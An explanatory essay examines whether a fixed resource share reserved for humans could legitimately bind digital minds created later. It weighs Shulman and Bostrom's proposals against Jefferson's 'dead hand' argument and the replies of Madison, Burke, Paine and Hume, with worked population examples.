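# Whether a resource share reserved for humans can bind digital minds created later

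## What a reserved human share is and why it would be fixed in advance

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It could be an emulation, which is a working software copy of a particular human brain, or an AI with a different design. If such minds ever exist, they will need energy, hardware and money, and any that have moral status (their interests matter for their own sake, as a person's do) will have some claim to a share of resources. They could also multiply very fast, so some writers have proposed a reserved human share, a part of all resources that a rule sets aside for biological humans and that stays theirs however many digital minds come later.

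The settlement is the agreement, law or constitution that fixes the share, and its founders are the people who make it. Most of those who would live under the settlement are later minds, meaning digital minds created after the founders have finished. When they came into existence, a share of resources would already be reserved for humans, on terms that nobody could have discussed with them. Whether those terms can rightfully bind them is an old question about political authority in an unfamiliar setting.

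### Whether there would be anyone to bind

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed experts on digital minds in 2025. The median respondent gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible, 65% that they will exist by 2100, and 20% that they will exist by 2030. These figures show that the possibility is more than a thought experiment, although nobody has a track record in forecasting this, and people who agree to answer such a survey probably take the idea more seriously than most.

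In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) hold that the right computation would be conscious on silicon as well as in a brain, and they cite the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block for opposing views. Pope Leo XIV raised a separate objection about law, telling AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported.

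These denials have different consequences. If no computer can have a mind, there are no later digital minds to wrong, and humans may divide the world among themselves. If the objection is only to legal personhood, a digital mind might still have interests that count, so it could have a complaint but no legal standing to bring it. Whether the settlement binds later minds is a question only if some of them would have moral status, which is assumed here for the sake of argument.

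### Why equal claims per head would squeeze humans out

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) starts from the fact that software can be copied exactly, and quickly wherever there is hardware to run it. A human baby takes nine months to develop before birth and many years to grow up, whereas a copied mind is an adult from the moment it starts. As long as a new digital mind's work pays for the machine it runs on, somebody has a reason to build another machine. The digital population could then grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries.

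The same process drives down wages. If firms go on making minds until a mind earns only what it costs to run, pay falls towards machine subsistence, the least income a digital mind needs to keep running. That may be well below what it takes to feed and house a person. Humans would have to live on property or public support, just as the number of claimants on public support was growing very fast. Many of the new claimants would have a strong case, since firms might delete older minds as soon as better ones could use the same hardware, so that huge numbers of digital minds died young when they could have lived for a very long time.

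Digital minds would probably need less energy than humans. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, Shulman and Bostrom infer that a digital mind of roughly human abilities could also think at least thousands of times faster than a person, given enough hardware. They argue that subjective time, the time that passes for the mind itself, is then what counts. A mind running at a thousand times human speed would live through ten thousand years in a calendar decade.

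Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does. They avoid Robert Nozick's older term, "utility monster", because they consider it insulting. They list nine routes by which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Several depend on what well-being is. For example, a mind built for pleasures beyond the human range qualifies only if pleasure is a large part of a good life. Copying and low running costs matter on almost any view of well-being.

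Non-utilitarians face this problem too. Suppose a state taxes the new wealth and pays everyone the same basic income to make up for jobs lost to AI, and digital minds have at least as good a claim to the payment as humans. Each copy of a digital mind is a new recipient, so the budget soon runs short. If the payments stay equal, they fall below what a human needs to survive before they fall to what a digital mind needs. If the state instead pays according to how much good the money does, humans fare no better, because a sum that would keep a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind alive for a year.

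In this story, humans starve even though nobody is greedy or hostile and each step applies a principle that many people already accept. Ordinary democratic principles would also entitle digital minds, as an enormous majority, to control the payments and the law of property.

Shulman and Bostrom think avoiding this would take some combination of favouring humans over minds with equal moral status and greater need, and limiting how fast digital minds may reproduce. Limiting human reproduction in this way would infringe reproductive liberty. To make such limits seem less strange, they imagine that people could pour garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes. They think societies would then surely ask would-be parents to post a bond, or issue permits under a quota. They add that a universal safety net shared with digital minds would need limits on reproduction in the short run,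 whereas one for humans alone could go without them for a very long time.

A reserved human share is a policy that favours humans, and it protects them even if nobody limits the copying of digital minds. But only digital minds then lose resources to crowding, since a billion more of them would leave the humans' portion unchanged and reduce what every other digital mind has.

### Three policies and the question they leave open

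Shulman and Bostrom compare three ways of dividing the resources of a technologically mature civilisation:

- Policy A gives 100% to humans.
- Policy B gives 100% to super-beneficiaries.
- Policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans.

A total utilitarian, who wants the largest sum of well-being no matter whose it is, would prefer to give digital minds all resources. If well-being rises in proportion to resources, reserving 0.01% for humans would be about 99.99% as good by that standard. Someone who judges by ordinary human interests would prefer to give humans everything. But Shulman and Bostrom think this person may find the 0.01% share more than 90% as good, because digital minds would make the world so much richer that even this share would far exceed everything humans own today.

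That second estimate is less reliable because it assumes diminishing returns, with humans soon having nearly everything they could want. *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a LessWrong post, contains an argument about inequality among humans that also applies here. Extra floor space in a mansion soon stops mattering, but extra years of life may not, and the number of years (or of computing steps for one's own thinking) that a person can buy grows almost in proportion to the energy they control. On that measure, C offers humans about a ten-thousandth of what A does. The estimate of 90% looks reasonable for most people today, who don't plan on that scale, but it is far too high for anyone who wants to live for billions of years.

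With that exception, C is attractive to people who don't yet know how things will turn out, because it does well under several moral theories and nobody is certain which one is right. It also gives each side less to fight over.

The arrangement looks different ex post, once the super-beneficiaries exist. The humans' 0.01% would do far more good in the super-beneficiaries' hands, by both their own standards and a utilitarian's, and somebody has to keep it from them. Shulman and Bostrom ask whether measures that a sensible compromise recommends beforehand are still permissible when they have to be carried out. As a test, they suggest asking whether we would accept the same measures among non-digital minds in comparable circumstances. They also warn that people once defended the oppression of many human groups on similar grounds, and they ask whether privileging humans over digital minds would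 amount to a doctrine of racial supremacy.

They tentatively suggest that preserving human property and privilege could be defensible as a practical compromise, and they compare it to the support that societies give to the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. They add that the case would be stronger if the later minds endorsed the arrangement, perhaps because their makers had designed them to. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a living majority supports the elderly and the Royal Family and could change its mind about either, while a reserved human share is meant to take that choice away from the majority.

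### How large a share, and of what

In their later paper, Bostrom and Shulman propose three minimum shares for discussion, though they do not yet confidently endorse them. They think the case for each is weaker than the case for the one before. The first is that everybody should get at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everybody should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, assuming that no extraterrestrials have a claim to them. The third is that "incumbent humanity" should control a significant fraction of all accessible resources and wealth, for example 10%, spread broadly. They also suggest setting aside more than 1% of humanity's allocation for the dead, whose wishes the living could still carry out.

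These minimums are very far apart. A quadrillionth each for 8 billion people adds up to 0.0008% of everything, less than a tenth of what Policy C gives humans. Ten per cent is a thousand times what Policy C gives them. The size matters because much of Policy C's appeal is that it takes almost nothing from the other side. A total utilitarian who gives up 0.01% of the possible value of the future loses very little, but giving up 10% is a real sacrifice and needs a stronger justification.

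Bostrom and Shulman observe that the overwhelming majority of future resources lies in outer space, even counting only the Solar System, so today's borders and title deeds do little to settle who will own them. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, proposes a way to divide these resources at the end of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario it published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly and hold back superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The galaxies are divided only after that. A contributor explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team moved this material from the main text to an epilogue and a supplement on space governance because they worried that Washington policymakers would find it too weird.

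People receive claims to space resources and may sell them, including for assets on Earth. A commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion of *AI 2040* put each person's claim at about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. *Contra AI 2040* adds that there might be a waiting period before anyone may sell, that the resources might be released in stages, and that 10% would go to people who have behaved altruistically. Rules against slavery and torture would apply everywhere. In the same Alignment Forum discussion, one of the scenario's authors told a critic that the epilogue was a concrete sketch of what solutions might look like, and that in practice humans should by then be leaving most such questions to AIs.

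This arrangement divides space early and for good, but it is not quite a reserved human share because owners can sell their claims to anyone who has the money, presumably including digital minds. *Contra AI 2040* predicts that ordinary people would sell cheaply and a few rich buyers would end up in control, as happened when Russia handed out vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet collapse. It proposes forbidding sales, along with any long lease or pledge that would amount to one. The Alignment Forum commenter doubted that there was enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. Whoever is right about the price, a share meant to stay human however many digital minds come later needs some restriction on sale, because its owners could otherwise sell it to them.

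### Why the founders would not wait

The main reason for founders to fix a human share in advance is that if they left the division to be negotiated once digital minds existed, humans would by then be a small minority, with a minority's votes. Bostrom and Shulman add that digital minds could make history move faster. If wars, revolutions and confiscations kept coming at their historical intervals, but on digital rather than human timescales, a person would have to live through an implausibly large number of them. Human security would therefore need far more durable protections than property owners have ever had. Founders can also influence what sort of minds are created, but only before those minds exist.

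Waiting also has defenders. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends considering a delay to large-scale space settlement, and limits on taking resources beyond Earth, because the first allocation could shape the future for a very long time. Bostrom and Shulman themselves advise against making too many specific permanent choices early. As a compromise, a founder might fix the humans' fraction now and leave the rest undecided. That would keep many options open, but a permanently fixed fraction is itself a specific permanent choice, and the one later minds would have most reason to dispute.

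### An example with numbers

To illustrate the dispute, suppose there are 8 billion humans, a number that does not change, and a fixed stock of resources. The founders reserve 10% of the stock for humans and leave 90% to digital minds, to be split equally within each group. One million digital minds are running on the day of the settlement, and their number doubles every year.

After *t* years there are 1,000,000 × 2^*t* digital minds. Each human has 10% of the stock divided by 8 billion, and each digital mind has 90% divided by the number of digital minds. The two shares are equal when there are 72 billion digital minds, or nine for every human.

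| Years since the settlement | Digital minds | One human's share compared with one digital mind's | What humans would hold together if everyone had an equal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 million | 1/72,000 | 99.99% |
| 13 | 8.2 billion | about 1/9 | 49% |
| 16 | 66 billion | about 9/10 | 11% |
| 23 | 8.4 trillion | about 117 times | 0.1% |

Digital minds match humans in number after about 13 years, and their share per head falls to the human level after about 16. For those first 16 years, the reserve gives humans less than an equal division among everybody would. (A more careful founder would make 10% a minimum and let humans hold more while digital minds were few.) After that, the reserve protects humans, and the ratio of a human's share to a digital mind's doubles every year. The founders never change the rule, yet the doubling of the digital population takes a human from a tiny fraction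 of a digital mind's share to more than a hundred times as much. This is not a forecast, since real growth would hit physical limits and real resources would not stay fixed.

### Legitimacy, justice and stability

One objection a digital mind in year 23 could make to the settlement is that 117 to 1 is too much. This is a complaint about justice, or whether the rule's content is fair, and the humans might have a decent reply. If a human life takes 120 times as much energy as a digital one, as in Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, then 117 times the resources gives a human slightly less life than a digital mind gets. That reply would no longer work a year later, when the ratio is 233 to 1.

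The digital mind might instead question the rule's legitimacy by asking what right the founders had to make rules for it. A rule is legitimate if somebody may rightfully impose and enforce it, and that depends at least partly on who made it and how. Fair content does not seem to be enough. A burglar who divides a family's savings fairly among the children has no authority to do so. People also have some duty to pay a tax passed by a properly elected parliament, even if the tax is unfair. So the founders cannot establish their authority just by showing that 10% was a reasonable figure.

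Neither complaint has much to do with whether the settlement would last. *On Owning Galaxies*, a sceptical essay, dismisses the idea that property rights would survive superintelligence. Perhaps 8.4 trillion digital minds could take the humans' share, but that would not show that they were entitled to it.

Even perfect stability would not make a settlement legitimate. The space supplement to *AI 2040* suggests that every probe sent to another star might carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman" to stop colonists from seizing what belongs to others. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) develops the idea into a system that could overpower anyone in its star system, and concedes that such a system might lock in a bad code. Bostrom and Shulman imagine similar "treaty bots", AIs built to enforce an agreement permanently. They note that these machines could uphold minority rights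 or tyrannical rule. Such machines would guard the humans' 10% just as reliably if the founders had no right to reserve it.

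## Jefferson's argument that one generation may not bind the next, and Madison's reply

The best-known argument that founders have no such right is in Thomas Jefferson's letter to James Madison of 6 September 1789. Jefferson was the American minister in Paris, and his country had just adopted a constitution with no expiry date. He had discussed the constitution the year before with the Marquis de Lafayette and Thomas Paine, in what Lafayette called a little "convention of our own" (Conner 2025, *Jefferson and Madison Letters*). In the letter, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. Lawyers call this the dead-hand objection, meaning that people of the past have no right to rule those now living.

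### From one person's land to a whole nation's

Jefferson starts from a premise he thinks self-evident, "that the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", and adds that the dead have neither powers nor rights over it. Someone who holds land in usufruct, a term from Roman law, may use it and keep what it yields but may not damage the land itself, as the Constitutional Law Foundation explains in *Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution, The Stewardship Doctrine*.

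"Usufruct" is an odd choice of word, because if the living have only a right to use the earth, someone else could still own it. Lechterman (2023), in *That the Earth Belongs in Usufruct to the Living*, points out that the owners could be the dead. He thinks Jefferson used the word loosely, to stress the weight of the living's claims. Taken literally, it also limits the living by requiring them to pass the earth on in good condition.

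Jefferson then considers a single landholder. When he dies, his land returns to society. If society has no inheritance rules, the first occupants take the land, and these will usually be his widow and children. If it has such rules, they may give the land to his family, to someone named in his will, or to a creditor. The recipient's claim then comes from the law of that society, not from any power of the dead man. So he cannot, by natural right, burden the land with debts that outlast him. If he could, he might spend several generations' income from it in his own lifetime, and the land would then belong to the dead.

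Jefferson continues that what is true of each person is true of all of them together, because a society has only the rights that its members hold between them. This step is open to doubt, because a town can own a well for centuries although none of its inhabitants lives that long, and if a lasting body can own things, perhaps it can owe them too. That reply would help the founders of a human reserve only if later digital minds were full members of the lasting body, since a town's debts don't fall on people it excludes from membership.

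Jefferson answers that a society does not last in the relevant sense. An heir has to pay his father's debts because a legislature above them both found it convenient to require it, a duty Jefferson calls "municipal only, not moral". No legislature stands above two successive generations. They have "no umpire but the law of nature", which treats them like two independent nations, so the French of 1700 could no more make laws for the French of 1789 than France can for Genoa. Lechterman observes that the analogy, taken to its conclusion, makes rule by the dead a form of colonialism.

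### How Jefferson arrived at 19 years

Generations don't have borders as nations do, so Jefferson has to say where one ends. He first imagines a society in which everybody is born on the same day, comes of age at 21 and dies at 55, just as the next generation comes of age. At 21 these people may bind themselves and their lands for 34 years, at 22 for 33 years, and at 54 for only one, so their successors receive the land free of debt.

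Real people die and come of age every day. Jefferson therefore lets a decision stand until a majority of those who were adults when they made it have died. To find out how long that takes, he uses a table of 23,994 deaths, arranged by age, from the French naturalist Buffon. He supposes a society in which 23,994 people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. It works out as follows:

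- The society always has 617,703 members.
- Of these, 348,417 are over 21.
- Half of those adults will be dead after 18 years and 8 months.

Jefferson rounds this to 19 years and concludes that neither a nation's representatives nor the whole nation assembled can validly extend a debt beyond that term.

Jefferson applies his argument to two hypothetical French debts. In the first, Louis XIV and Louis XV have borrowed so much in Genoa that the interest equals the entire income from the land of France. Jefferson says the French of 1789 would not have to leave the country to their creditors, because their right to the soil came from nature and not from their predecessors. In the second, Louis XV's generation borrows money to eat, drink and be merry, on terms of no payments for 19 years and 12⅝% a year for ever after. (A debt of 100 growing at 5% for 19 years becomes about 253, and 5% of that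 is about 12⅝.) Most of the borrowers would be dead before the first payment fell due, and Jefferson says their successors would owe nothing.

The 10% human reserve described earlier works similarly. Digital minds lose nothing to it for about 16 years, and after that the losses fall mostly on minds that did not exist when the founders agreed to it.

Jefferson wanted the new French constitution to declare all future debts void after 19 years, which would make lenders more cautious and wars harder to finance. He was not urging France to default on its existing debt, which he thought was small enough to pay as a matter of honour or expediency.

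Jefferson then extends the argument to law. He argues that the living are masters of their own persons as well as of the earth, and that government deals only with persons and property. A constitution or law therefore expires with the people who made it, and enforcing it after 19 years is "an act of force, and not of right".

The number depends on how long people live, and Jefferson says that it would vary with climate and occupation. It also depends on the population staying the same size. In his imaginary society, newcomers make up half of the adults just when half of the old adults have died. In a fast-growing population, newcomers reach half sooner. In the earlier example of yearly doubling, they outnumber everybody who was alive at the settlement, human or digital, after about 13 years, even if nobody has died. A rule based on deaths would make this new majority wait, perhaps indefinitely.

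Shai Agmon argues in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations* that even for humans, a vote every 19 years fails Jefferson's own standard of consent, because it leaves out everyone who comes of age between votes and overrides everyone who loses the vote. A person who turns 21 the day after a vote waits 19 years for the next, which a digital mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience as 19,000 years. Nineteen years is therefore not a natural boundary, but it is still plausible that a decision loses authority as the people who made it are replaced.

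### Why the power to repeal was not enough for Jefferson

Jefferson argues that the power to repeal a law does not leave a generation as free as an expiry date would. Anyone who offers repeal as an equivalent, he says, has already admitted that the generation has a right to be free of the law. Repeal might be equivalent if the majority could always get its way fairly and without obstruction, but no form of government allows that. The people cannot all assemble, their representation is unequal, and every bill has to get past various checks. Factions capture public councils and bribery corrupts them. An expiry date shifts the work of overcoming these obstacles from the law's opponents to its supporters.

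Later minds who wanted to end a human reserve would face the same obstacles, and the reserve's wealthy owners would have strong reason to add more. The obstacles would be greater still if the founders had entrenched the reserve by making it harder to change than ordinary law.

The letter also deals with people who have paid for old privileges. Jefferson has in mind the France of 1789, with its inherited offices, feudal dues, perpetual monopolies, and lands given forever to the church, hospitals and colleges. He argues that a legislature could grant such things only for its own time. Even someone who paid full price in good faith therefore bought what the seller had no right to convey, and any compensation is generosity. On this view, a human who bought part of another human's portion of the reserve in year 30 could not demand the money back from digital minds who abolished the reserve in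 year 31.

That harms the buyer, and it would harm the market more, because few people would pay much for a title in year 29 if everyone knew it might lapse without compensation.

### What the living owe for what the dead built

Madison's letter to Jefferson of 4 February 1790 calls the idea "a great one" and then takes much of it apart. Madison offers only first thoughts, and he divides the acts of a society into three classes:

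- the constitution
- laws containing commitments that the legislature cannot revoke at will, such as public debts
- ordinary laws, which it can revoke.

Madison firmly disagrees with Jefferson in principle as well as in practice only on the commitments. If the earth is nature's gift to the living, he says, then their title covers the earth "in its natural State only". The dead have improved it, and the living who benefit have an obligation that they can meet only by carrying out the wishes that came with the improvements. Wurman (2014), in *The Original Understanding of Constitutional Legitimacy*, quotes a different wording of the letter, in which the living owe the improvers a "proportionate obedience". On that wording, the living owe more obedience for larger improvements, but never unlimited obedience.

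Some debts also pay for things that posterity needs. Madison's example is a war to repel a conquest, since the harm of being conquered lasts for many generations. He thinks the American debt from the War of Independence may have been incurred mainly for posterity's benefit. Nineteen years might be too short to repay such debts, and it seems fair that people who enjoy the independence should help pay for it.

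Madison then says that the burdens the dead pass on must not exceed the advances they made. He adds that few of the burdens nations have inherited would pass this test, so he was not defending everything the past has imposed.

Later minds would inherit power stations, chip factories, and all of human science, and Madison's test allows the founders of a human reserve to claim an obligation in return. (Whether the founders may also count the minds' own existence as a benefit is a separate question.) But most of what a reserve would cover is still in its natural state, since, as Bostrom and Shulman observe, most future resources lie in space. On Madison's own premise, that part belongs to the living with no such obligation attached.

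The founders might reply that space resources are worthless to anyone who cannot reach them, and that human technology made them reachable. This is partly right. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the value of everything could fairly be credited to human work done before the settlement. A 10% reserve would then be five times what the founders had contributed. Nobody knows how to calculate the real figure, but a reserve of 0.01% would be easier to justify on this ground than one of 10%.

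How long the benefit lasts also matters. A bridge that stands for a hundred years might justify tolls for that long, but not after it has fallen down. A permanent reserve for humans would therefore have to be justified by a contribution that never loses its value. Basic science might qualify, if later minds would not soon have discovered it themselves.

*Our Posterity* (2026), an essay on the rights of future generations, combines the two positions. A generation may use up some assets to build more valuable ones, as Madison would allow, so long as it does not hand on a depleted or encumbered estate, which was Jefferson's worry. A human reserve would easily meet the first condition, since digital minds would receive far more than humans started with. It would have more difficulty meeting the second, because a permanent claim on a tenth of everything is an encumbrance in the ordinary sense.

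### What happens on the day the laws run out

Madison's objections to an expiring constitution are practical. A government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and each revision would stir up factions that might not otherwise exist. If the government expired on a fixed date unless renewed, and the renewal did not pass in time, the country would have an interregnum, a period with no lawful government.

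Madison argued that letting ordinary laws expire would also be dangerous, because most property rights depend on them. If the legislature did not renew those laws in advance, the rights would vanish, and he expected "the most violent struggles" between people who wanted to restore the old distribution of property and people who wanted a new one. Property would lose value as the expiry date approached, steady work would pay less, and shrewd speculators would gain at everybody else's expense.

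Madison replies that if factions and procedural checks can stop a majority from repealing a bad law, as Jefferson says, they can also stop it from renewing a good one. Both men are right about this. Whatever happens by default has an advantage, so the choice of default should depend on whether it would be worse to keep a bad law or lose a good one.

There is a good reason for a human reserve to continue until somebody ends it. If it lapsed by accident, humans without other income could starve within weeks, and restoring it later would not undo those deaths. If it lasted too long, digital minds could later recover most of the resources they had gone without. But this reason covers only what humans need to live, so it does not apply to a claim to a distant galaxy.

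Wurman reads Madison as arguing mainly from prudence. On this reading, founding a government is so difficult that people should rarely attempt it, and they may do well to obey an imperfectly legitimate constitution. That is sensible advice to those who inherit a constitution, but it does not show that the founders had a right to impose one. The same advice would apply to a conqueror's laws if overthrowing them were dangerous enough.

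Madison saw no way to avoid these dangers except tacit consent, which is inferred when people do not openly dissent. Even so, he told Jefferson he would be glad to see the principle announced in the proceedings of the United States, as a "salutary curb" on a living generation tempted to burden its successors unjustly.

### Burke and Paine on binding posterity for ever

In *Reflections on the Revolution in France* (1790), the Anglo-Irish politician Edmund Burke explains what generations owe each other by describing society as a partnership in science, art and virtue. Its purposes take many generations to achieve, so the dead and the unborn are partners along with the living. Burke contrasts this with a partnership to trade in pepper and coffee, which the partners may dissolve when they please.

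Burke's image of society as a partnership between generations gives later minds a reason not to discard everything they inherit. It gives the founders less support than they might hope for, because the unborn are partners too, and a partner who writes the terms alone and in his own favour has to justify them. The image also doesn't settle who should decide when the partners disagree, which is the point at issue.

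The English Parliament that put William and Mary on the throne after the revolution of 1688 passed a law submitting the people, "their heirs and posterities, for EVER", and Burke took this to have ended any right of the English to choose their own government. Paine replies in *The Rights of Man* that Parliament could act for the people who had delegated power to it, but the unborn had delegated nothing. "Man has no property in man", he writes, and no generation has property in the generations that follow. He adds that no English parent or master could bind anybody past the age of 21, so it was hard to see how Parliament could bind all posterity.

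In *The Rights of Man*, Paine is more accepting of old laws than Jefferson, though scholars often treat the two as allies on this subject. Paine thinks a law stays in force because the living could repeal it and have not, and "the non-repealing passes for consent". Jefferson thought repeal was too difficult for its absence to imply consent. Even Paine's argument doesn't support a clause that forbids its own repeal, and he says that such clauses "become null, by attempting to become immortal".

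On Paine's view, a reserve that later minds are free to abolish would bind them until they did so. But the founders want a reserve because they expect to be outvoted, and each step they take to stop a digital majority from abolishing it removes some of the authority Paine would grant it. Enforcement by machine makes this worse. Laws made by the dead ordinarily depend on living judges and police officers, who can change their minds. If a nightwatchman of the kind imagined in *AI 2040* made repeal physically impossible, we could infer nothing about what the living wanted from their failure to repeal the reserve.

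### Silkworms, butterflies and people

Four decades before Jefferson wrote, the philosopher David Hume imagined in *Of the Original Contract* that one whole generation left at once and another replaced it, "as is the case with silk-worms and butterflies". The new generation, if it had sense enough, might then choose its own government without regard to its ancestors' laws. But in human society somebody dies and somebody is born every hour, so Hume argues that stability requires newcomers to conform to the established constitution and stay close to the path their fathers followed. He allows for gradual improvement, but says that no individual is entitled to make violent innovations.

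Jefferson's mortality table can serve as an answer to Hume, since it produces a date even for a population that is constantly changing. But the overlap between generations weakens his comparison of them to independent nations. A woman of 40 votes alongside people of 80 and people of 20, inherits from some of them and brings up others. They are fellow citizens with duties to one another, and there is no day when the law of one group becomes foreign to another. A newcomer to such a society can reasonably go along with existing arrangements, but it doesn't follow that she must do so for ever, since the newcomers eventually become the whole society.

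Digital minds might arrive and leave in whole generations, as butterflies do. A company could start a million adult copies one day and retire every copy of an older model the next. Human societies absorb newcomers slowly, as children, and have about two decades to teach them the local customs. A large cohort of digital adults could set up its own institutions almost at once, so Hume's reason for conforming to existing rules would apply to it with less force. His reason would still apply to the humans living alongside them, who would have made plans and had children relying on those rules.

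### How much of the objection is left

Madison argues that the living owe something because they have accepted a benefit, and that the size of the benefit limits the debt. He never claims that the dead have rights. Lechterman offers a modern defence of Jefferson's premise that they have none. Some philosophers hold that a being has natural rights if it can make choices, and others that it has them if things can go well or badly for it. Lechterman thinks the dead meet neither condition. If he is right, the living could grant Bostrom and Shulman's allocation for the dead out of kindness, but the dead would have no right to it. Founders also could not give humans a permanent claim to a tenth of everything merely by declaring one before they die.

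To show that laws expire automatically, Jefferson also had to show that generations are separate nations, which is doubtful because, as Hume observed, they overlap. He had to show too that expiry is a workable way to free the living, which Madison's warning about an interregnum makes doubtful. His remaining premises support the weaker conclusion that the living may revise what they inherit and should have a real opportunity to do so.

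Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* argues that the dead-hand objection, in its most general form, would rule out republican constitutions altogether, since a constitution uses rules made in the past to steady the present. Digital minds created later would hardly want a rule against enslaving them to lapse because of its age, though it would be just as old as the human reserve. The essay distinguishes the general objection from narrower ones, such as that a constitution is too difficult to amend. These depend on the details of the constitution, and a permanent reserve is especially vulnerable to them. *Whose Constitution* (2019) concludes that very rigid constitutions are incompatible with justice between generations, because they deny later people self-rule and may also make them worse off.

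In *Dead Hand Arguments and Constitutional Interpretation*, the legal scholar Adam Samaha (2008) separates the reasons for treating an old text as law from the question of how to read it. He thinks a theory of authority is useful for measuring how strong one source of law is when others bear on the same decision, and that even a constitution can be assessed this way. His view suggests that a resource share reserved for humans could have some authority without always prevailing, so it need not be classed as either "binding" or "void". It might outweigh an ordinary tax law but give way to a considered decision by humans and digital minds together.

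Courts also reinterpret old texts. *Heller & Originalism's Dead Hand* examines a case in which the US Supreme Court said it was enforcing the decisions of eighteenth-century Americans, and finds signs that it was enforcing the beliefs of people who lived much later. A reserved share of 10% leaves less room for this than a broad phrase does, although judges could still argue about whether an emulation of a human brain counts as human.

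Lechterman writes about charitable foundations, perhaps the closest thing in present law to a share of resources set aside for ever. Between 1985 and 2011, the number of private foundations in the United States grew from 31,171 to 92,990, and their assets grew from $95 billion to $641 billion after inflation. He does not want to abolish them. He notes that people can tolerate their neighbours' choices partly because their neighbours have to tolerate theirs, whereas the living cannot affect the dead in return. But he thinks control by the dead is objectionable only to the extent that they are bad judges of distant conditions, and that the law should stop them from restricting the living on the basis of beliefs that have proved false. Courts can already change the terms of some charitable trusts under a doctrine called cy-près, and he wants reform to go further.

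By that standard, the founders are good judges of what it takes to keep a human being alive, which is unlikely to change much while humans have bodies. But they know almost nothing about how many digital minds there will be, what those minds will need, or what anyone will be able to do with a tenth of the accessible universe. Their judgement therefore deserves far more deference when they guarantee humans enough to live on than when they reserve a fixed percentage of all resources for them.

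## What becomes of the objection when the founders are still alive

Under Jefferson's rule, a decision lapses once most of the adults who made it have died. The founders of a human reserve might live much longer than he assumed. Bostrom and Shulman think that advanced AI could give humans extreme longevity, and that a person could survive as an emulation of her own brain, much as people survive a coma. If no founder ever dies, the decision never lapses, even though later minds might outnumber the founders within a few years.

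### Three ways to time the limit

In the earlier example, there are 8 billion humans and a million digital minds on the day of the settlement, and the digital population doubles every year. Suppose everybody alive on that day counts as a founder and none of them dies. The table compares Jefferson's rule with two possible replacements. One ends the settlement when later minds outnumber the founders. The other ends it when a digital mind running 1,000 times faster than a human has lived through 19 years.

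| When the settlement lapses | Time since the settlement | Later minds by then |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the founders have died | Never | Any number |
| Later minds outnumber the founders | About 13 years | 8 billion |
| A fast digital mind has lived 19 years | About 7 days | About 13,000 |

Founders who do not age can still die in accidents. But if each had a one-in-2,000 chance of dying every year, it would take nearly 1,400 years for about half of them to die. Their eventual deaths would therefore do little to help a digital mind created in the first decade.

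In 1789 Jefferson assumed an unchanging population, in which the old majority died out on the same day a new one arrived, so he did not have to say which event mattered. He came closer to choosing in an 1816 letter about Virginia's constitution, *Thomas Jefferson, to Samuel Kercheval*, where he writes that after about 19 years "a new majority is come into place". The constitution was by then 40 years old, and his tables implied that two-thirds of the original adults were dead. He asks whether the surviving third had any right to hold the other two-thirds of the present adults to laws the survivors had made, and he plainly thinks not. The survivors were living founders, and in his view they lacked that right because they had become a minority.

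*Extract from Thomas Jefferson to John Cartwright*, a letter of June 1824, is more ambiguous. Jefferson allows a generation to bind itself for as long as its majority is alive, after which another majority holds all the same powers. Founders who never died could cite the first part of that rule, since most of them would always be alive. But his reason for the limit is that a different majority has taken over, which can happen without anyone dying.

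The seven-day rule fits Jefferson's reasoning worst. He chose 19 years as the time it takes for a new majority to form, not as the amount of experience after which a law becomes outdated. After a week, later minds would make up about one in 600,000 of the population, so there would be no new majority.

Subjective time does affect how long newcomers have to wait, since a fast mind would experience a few calendar years as thousands. Agmon calls people who come of age between two constitutional votes a "lost generation", and he points out that living founders, not dead ones, rule them. In Jefferson's unchanging population, the lost generation makes up half of the adults by the next vote. In the example, it would make up 98.5% of all minds after 19 years.

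More frequent votes would shorten the wait. Agmon considers a vote every four years and thinks shorter intervals make political turmoil more likely. The philosopher Michael Otsuka, whom he discusses, is less worried about Jefferson's original interval, because the legislatures of Israel and Britain can already change their constitutions by simple majority and seldom do. Neither had in mind weekly votes, which would make a human who lived to 80 face more than 4,000 votes on whether she could keep her livelihood.

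Counting heads also has a weakness, because people can deliberately change the date on which the settlement ends. Anyone with enough hardware could end it in an afternoon by starting more than 8 billion copies. The founders could postpone the end indefinitely by capping the number of later minds just below their own. They might also copy themselves, and Shulman and Bostrom think it may be unclear whether an exact copy of a mind is a new person or the same person running twice. They suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies. A rule like this would prevent the abuse, but if the founders write it, they also decide when their own authority ends.

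### Rule by those who came first

Later minds can object that the people who arrived first made rules for everyone who came afterwards and are still there to enforce them. The objection to being ruled by the dead does not apply while the founders are alive.

In *Sovereignty across living generations* (2025), the philosopher Axel Gosseries gives two reasons for denying that old decisions have authority. The more important one is that people should have power in proportion to how far a decision affects them, and nothing decided now can affect the dead. This does not count against living founders, since abolishing the reserve would affect them a great deal. His other reason, which still applies when the founders are alive, is that people's latest decision overrides their earlier ones, as a patient's latest instructions replace her old ones. In year 23 the founders may say that they still want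 the reserve, and that opinion deserves to be heard along with everyone else's, but the fact that they also wanted it in year 0 gives it no extra weight.

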